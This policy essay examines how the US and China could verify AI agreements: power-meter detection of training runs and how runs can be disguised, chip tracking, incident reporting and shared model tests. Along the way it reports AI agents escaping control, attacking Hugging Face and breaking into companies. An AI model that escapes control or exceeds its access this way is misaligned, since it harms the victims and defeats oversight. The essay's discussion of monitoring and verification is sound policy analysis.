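Power meters could be fitted to existing data centres, outside the operator's control. During a training run, thousands of chips calculate at high power, then draw less while they exchange results, and repeat this about once a second. Chips running a model for customers draw power less regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows the training rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. In simulated five-minute readings, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of readings where no such run was under way.

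A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a compliant data centre would set off about three false alarms a day. Inspectors would do better to judge a whole day at once. At a stricter setting, with false alarms in 0.1% of cases, the program still detected at least 87% of runs whose operators used the best disguise the researchers could find. In small-scale training, that disguise required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. If the cost rose in proportion, a $100 million run would cost $193 million to $367 million if disguised.

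These results come from a mathematical model of a data centre's power use, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger the alarm. A bigger problem for checking the pauses of 2026 is that most were partial. OpenAI held back its largest run while smaller ones continued, and power readings don't show which model the chips are training. Much of what OpenAI stopped was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks, and that practice may look like ordinary use on a meter.

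The equipment is also suited to periods longer than most of these pauses. Baker and colleagues considered the use of thousands of chips over several months, whereas OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days.

A meter is useful only at a known site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements and concludes that the search for hidden chips would fail first as dangerous training came to need less computing. Satellites reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has located the sites of 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It could not trace about 4.5 million chips to a particular company, and it attributed 1.1 million of those to China. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need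 less than 1% of that 1.1 million.

Training records would show things that a meter can't, such as which model a company was training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that inspectors review training runs and the data used in them, but notes that methods for proving that particular data produced a particular model are not ready. The records also contain the kind of core technology that Liu Chong says neither country should have to hand over. To protect it, Baker and colleagues suggest using a small group of computers that both sides have secured to repeat part of the declared training and check the result. The inspectors would then need to learn only whether it matched. Baker and colleagues still list building such computers as an unsolved problem.

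Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that people on site can often substitute for missing technology. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a last resort for cases where the monitoring isn't trusted. A country would switch off or disconnect its AI chips and let the rival's inspectors confirm it. That would settle whether those chips were training anything, but it would also cut off the customers they serve, so proving a training pause this way would cost a company much more than the pause itself.

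Whistleblowers need no new equipment, but they need a safe place to report. An engineer in Hangzhou who told Washington about a concealed AI escape would risk prosecution, as might an American engineer who told Beijing. Each would have to report to their own government, which might also want to keep the matter quiet. Outside evaluators face a similar limit. American companies have begun to let some in. Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that China has not proposed independent monitors inside companies and relies on developers' duties, state-backed standards and outside testing.

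Shared tests come closest to what Bessent expects from the dialogue. An American and a Chinese institute could run the same tasks on the same open model and compare scores. If one counted 12 violations and the other 40, they would learn that they define a violation differently, without either revealing a secret model. They would still have to keep some test questions from developers, who could otherwise train a model to pass.

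Sharing tests can also spread dangerous knowledge. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) notes that working out how to test for a new ability is sometimes close to working out how to build it. He gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable as something worth sharing even with an adversary. Tests of whether an agent stays within its permissions would therefore be better to share first than tests of whether it can design a pathogen.

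### Reasons to misapply a term

A developer that reports an escape may lose customers, face lawsuits or have to postpone a share sale. If the agent left few traces, the developer may lose nothing by staying silent. Officials also have reasons to overlook an escape, since a report could weaken Beijing's claim that it governs AI responsibly or Washington's claim that its companies can police themselves. When a definition contains a word like "serious", developers and officials can avoid reporting an incident without lying, because a cautious lawyer can usually find a reading that excludes it.

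Governments may be tempted to apply the terms too readily to a rival's products. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned the model internally. American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. Tsinghua CISS worries that such reciprocal actions could escalate and undermine the dialogue. Either government's suspicion might be justified, but an agreed term like "dangerously autonomous" would also give both a respectable reason to keep a competitor out of their market. A third country can check the accusation by repeating the test if the model is open, but has to ask the developer for access if it is closed.

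A company could misreport why it paused training. Large training runs stop when hardware fails or engineers find a mistake, and a company that wanted credit for caution could later claim it had stopped one for safety. After a real escape, it might call the stop maintenance to avoid questions. The one-day reporting deadline in the sample clause would make both kinds of misreporting harder if the report had to name the trigger, because the company would have to give a reason before it knew which explanation would look best.

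### Open Chinese models and closed American ones

The leading Chinese models are mostly open and the leading American ones mostly closed, so an identically worded rule can burden one side much more. If every developer had to give its parameters to the other country's testers, Moonshot AI would lose little because it already publishes them, but OpenAI would be handing over its most valuable property. If nobody could offer a model with dangerous hacking skills to unidentified users, OpenAI could check its customers' identities, but Moonshot would have to stop releasing such models openly, and it could not recall the copies people already had.

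Liu wants American companies to disclose first because of this difference. Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, went further before the September summit. It said substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked on its own companies, the Associated Press reported.

Chinese companies could also disclose more. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety evaluation results with any release over the previous year, according to Concordia AI figures in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). A common duty to report test results and escapes, for open and closed models, would require new disclosures from both sides.

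Bessent sees the danger mainly on the Chinese side. In October he told Axios that many Chinese models had at least 80% of the capability of American ones but no safeguards, and could go anywhere in the world, World Journal reported. On 20 November he claimed that any AI-based attack seen today comes from Chinese models (Folha de Pernambuco, *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*). Taken literally, this is wrong, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and Anthropic's models broke into three companies.

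More evidence supports a narrower claim, that Chinese models are easier to misuse. Some of it comes from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation of Moonshot's July model. Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking but ahead of GLM-5.2, and it helped with attacks "without pushback", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. TechInformed adds that the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions. The capability comparison therefore shows what the American models could do without safeguards, not what an ordinary customer would get. The estimate for Kimi K3 was also less certain than the others because it relied on a single benchmark.

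CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked some requests but allowed help with developing attacks, so Bessent's phrase "no safeguards" is too strong for that model. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which an earlier Kimi model, K2.5, refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did.

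CAISI belongs to the department that restricts chip sales to China, and some Americans want to use its findings against Chinese companies. CNAS (2026), a Center for a New American Security publication, cites five CAISI reports on Chinese models to argue for going "on offense" against China's AI developers. Other countries therefore have a reason to repeat the tests, and they can do so because the models are open. On present evidence, a criminal can get more help from an open Chinese model than from a protected American one, but the American models could do more damage if they escaped or lost their protections.

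Open models also have defensive uses. The Straits Times reported that Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in, used the open model GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. A rule that kept open models from attackers could also have prevented Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2.

The difference between the two industries may shrink. Reuters reported in July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Tech Policy Press says China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and available only to approved users. If that happens, Beijing will have less reason to oppose limits on access, and American testers will lose their best way to examine Chinese AI.

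### Why Chinese readers doubt American warnings

American companies' warnings about their own technology have not persuaded many people in China. After the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for slower development in September, a *China Daily* editorial dismissed their appeals as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, Channel NewsAsia reported.

ChinaTalk attributes part of this reaction to Chinese political analysts, who look for explanations of American debates in company accounts and opinion polls and underestimate how sincerely some Americans hold their beliefs. Technologists, by contrast, are angry because they have discovered that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, wrote in a widely shared post that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the most advanced AI available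 to everyone. Most of the online comments supported him.

The distrust has some basis. A company can gain from calling its own model dangerous, because the warning also advertises how powerful the model is. Such warnings can still be true, but a Chinese official who hears that an American model has reached a high level of autonomy may suspect that the company is promoting its product. Officials can check a report more easily if it lists the internet addresses an escaped agent is using, because they can search for those addresses in network logs.

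### When unverified terms still help

McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that any agreement constraining China's AI development would be "impossible to verify" and that China would be unlikely to keep it. As evidence of Beijing's intentions, he cites the 2024 Geneva talks, where, in his account, the Americans described shared risks and the Chinese complained about chip controls. He adds that Chinese military strategists see arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, raised the same objection in September, telling Fox News that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press.

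R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* describes two ways a formal agreement could fail, both of which would leave the countries that comply behind. A country could leave the treaty and build what it wants while the others are still bound, or it could stay in and cheat.

McGuire proposes tightening export controls until the American lead grows from about eight months to 18 or 24. He thinks China would then have more to gain from limits on both sides, and would comply for fear that superior American AI would detect any violation. He therefore expects verification to become possible only after the United States has pulled further ahead. It is uncertain whether a larger lead would have that effect. Better AI might help analysts search satellite images and intercepted messages, but it wouldn't get an inspector into a data centre, and a government under maximum pressure may be less willing to let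 one in.

McGuire is largely right, for now, about a promise to limit training. Most of the tools in the table are unfinished, and those that already work need the other side's permission or an employee willing to talk. But his argument is about limits on capability, and a common vocabulary would mostly serve more modest purposes. VOA reported that McGuire himself told a panel that dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure.

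Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, doesn't think talks need to begin with trust. If Chinese officials say they take a risk very seriously, the Americans can't simply believe them, but over several meetings they can usually tell whether the Chinese have thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards. He regards binding agreements as a bonus and accepts that such modest exchanges may not be enough.

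Terms whose use isn't verified are most useful when both sides gain from an accurate message, as they can with "security incident". If an American AI agent entered a Chinese port's server during a test, Washington would want Beijing to believe it was an accident, and Beijing would want to block the agent without preparing for a conflict. An honest warning would help both, and the port could compare it with its own logs.

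Neither side can check the other's reports in every case. A government could try to pass off espionage as an accident, although logs of the agent's actions would limit what it could plausibly claim. If they showed that the agent went straight to the navy's shipping schedules and touched nothing else, the government would have trouble arguing that it got there by accident. A government also gains little from reporting an escape that nobody abroad could have noticed, except perhaps that its other reports become more believable. An agreement should therefore start with agents that enter the other country's systems, because hiding those incidents is risky and the victim can check what is reported.

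The US and China have reason to share only some of what they know about "dangerous autonomy". Both gain from learning that a certain kind of agent tends to escape, because both build such agents. But a developer that reports exactly how capable its model is may help a rival or invite restrictions on its own product. The two governments could exchange test methods and results for open models now, and wait to exchange ratings of secret models until they can confirm them.

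A promise to pause training fails the test because each side would like the other to stop while it carries on. If Chinese models are seven months behind, an American company that secretly trained through a six-week joint pause could extend the American lead by about a fifth. A Chinese company that did the same could narrow the gap by about as much. Even if both governments would prefer a real pause to a race, each has to worry that the other is cheating, and common wording does not remove that worry.

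A shared vocabulary can help engineers find out what a training pause would look like on their instruments. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on satellite monitoring and on-site inspection methods for arms control. American and Chinese engineers could begin with one ordinary data centre in each country, where the operator starts and stops training runs at times the inspectors don't know. Both sides would then learn how often power meter readings lead inspectors to the wrong conclusion about whether training has stopped, before either side had to rely on them.
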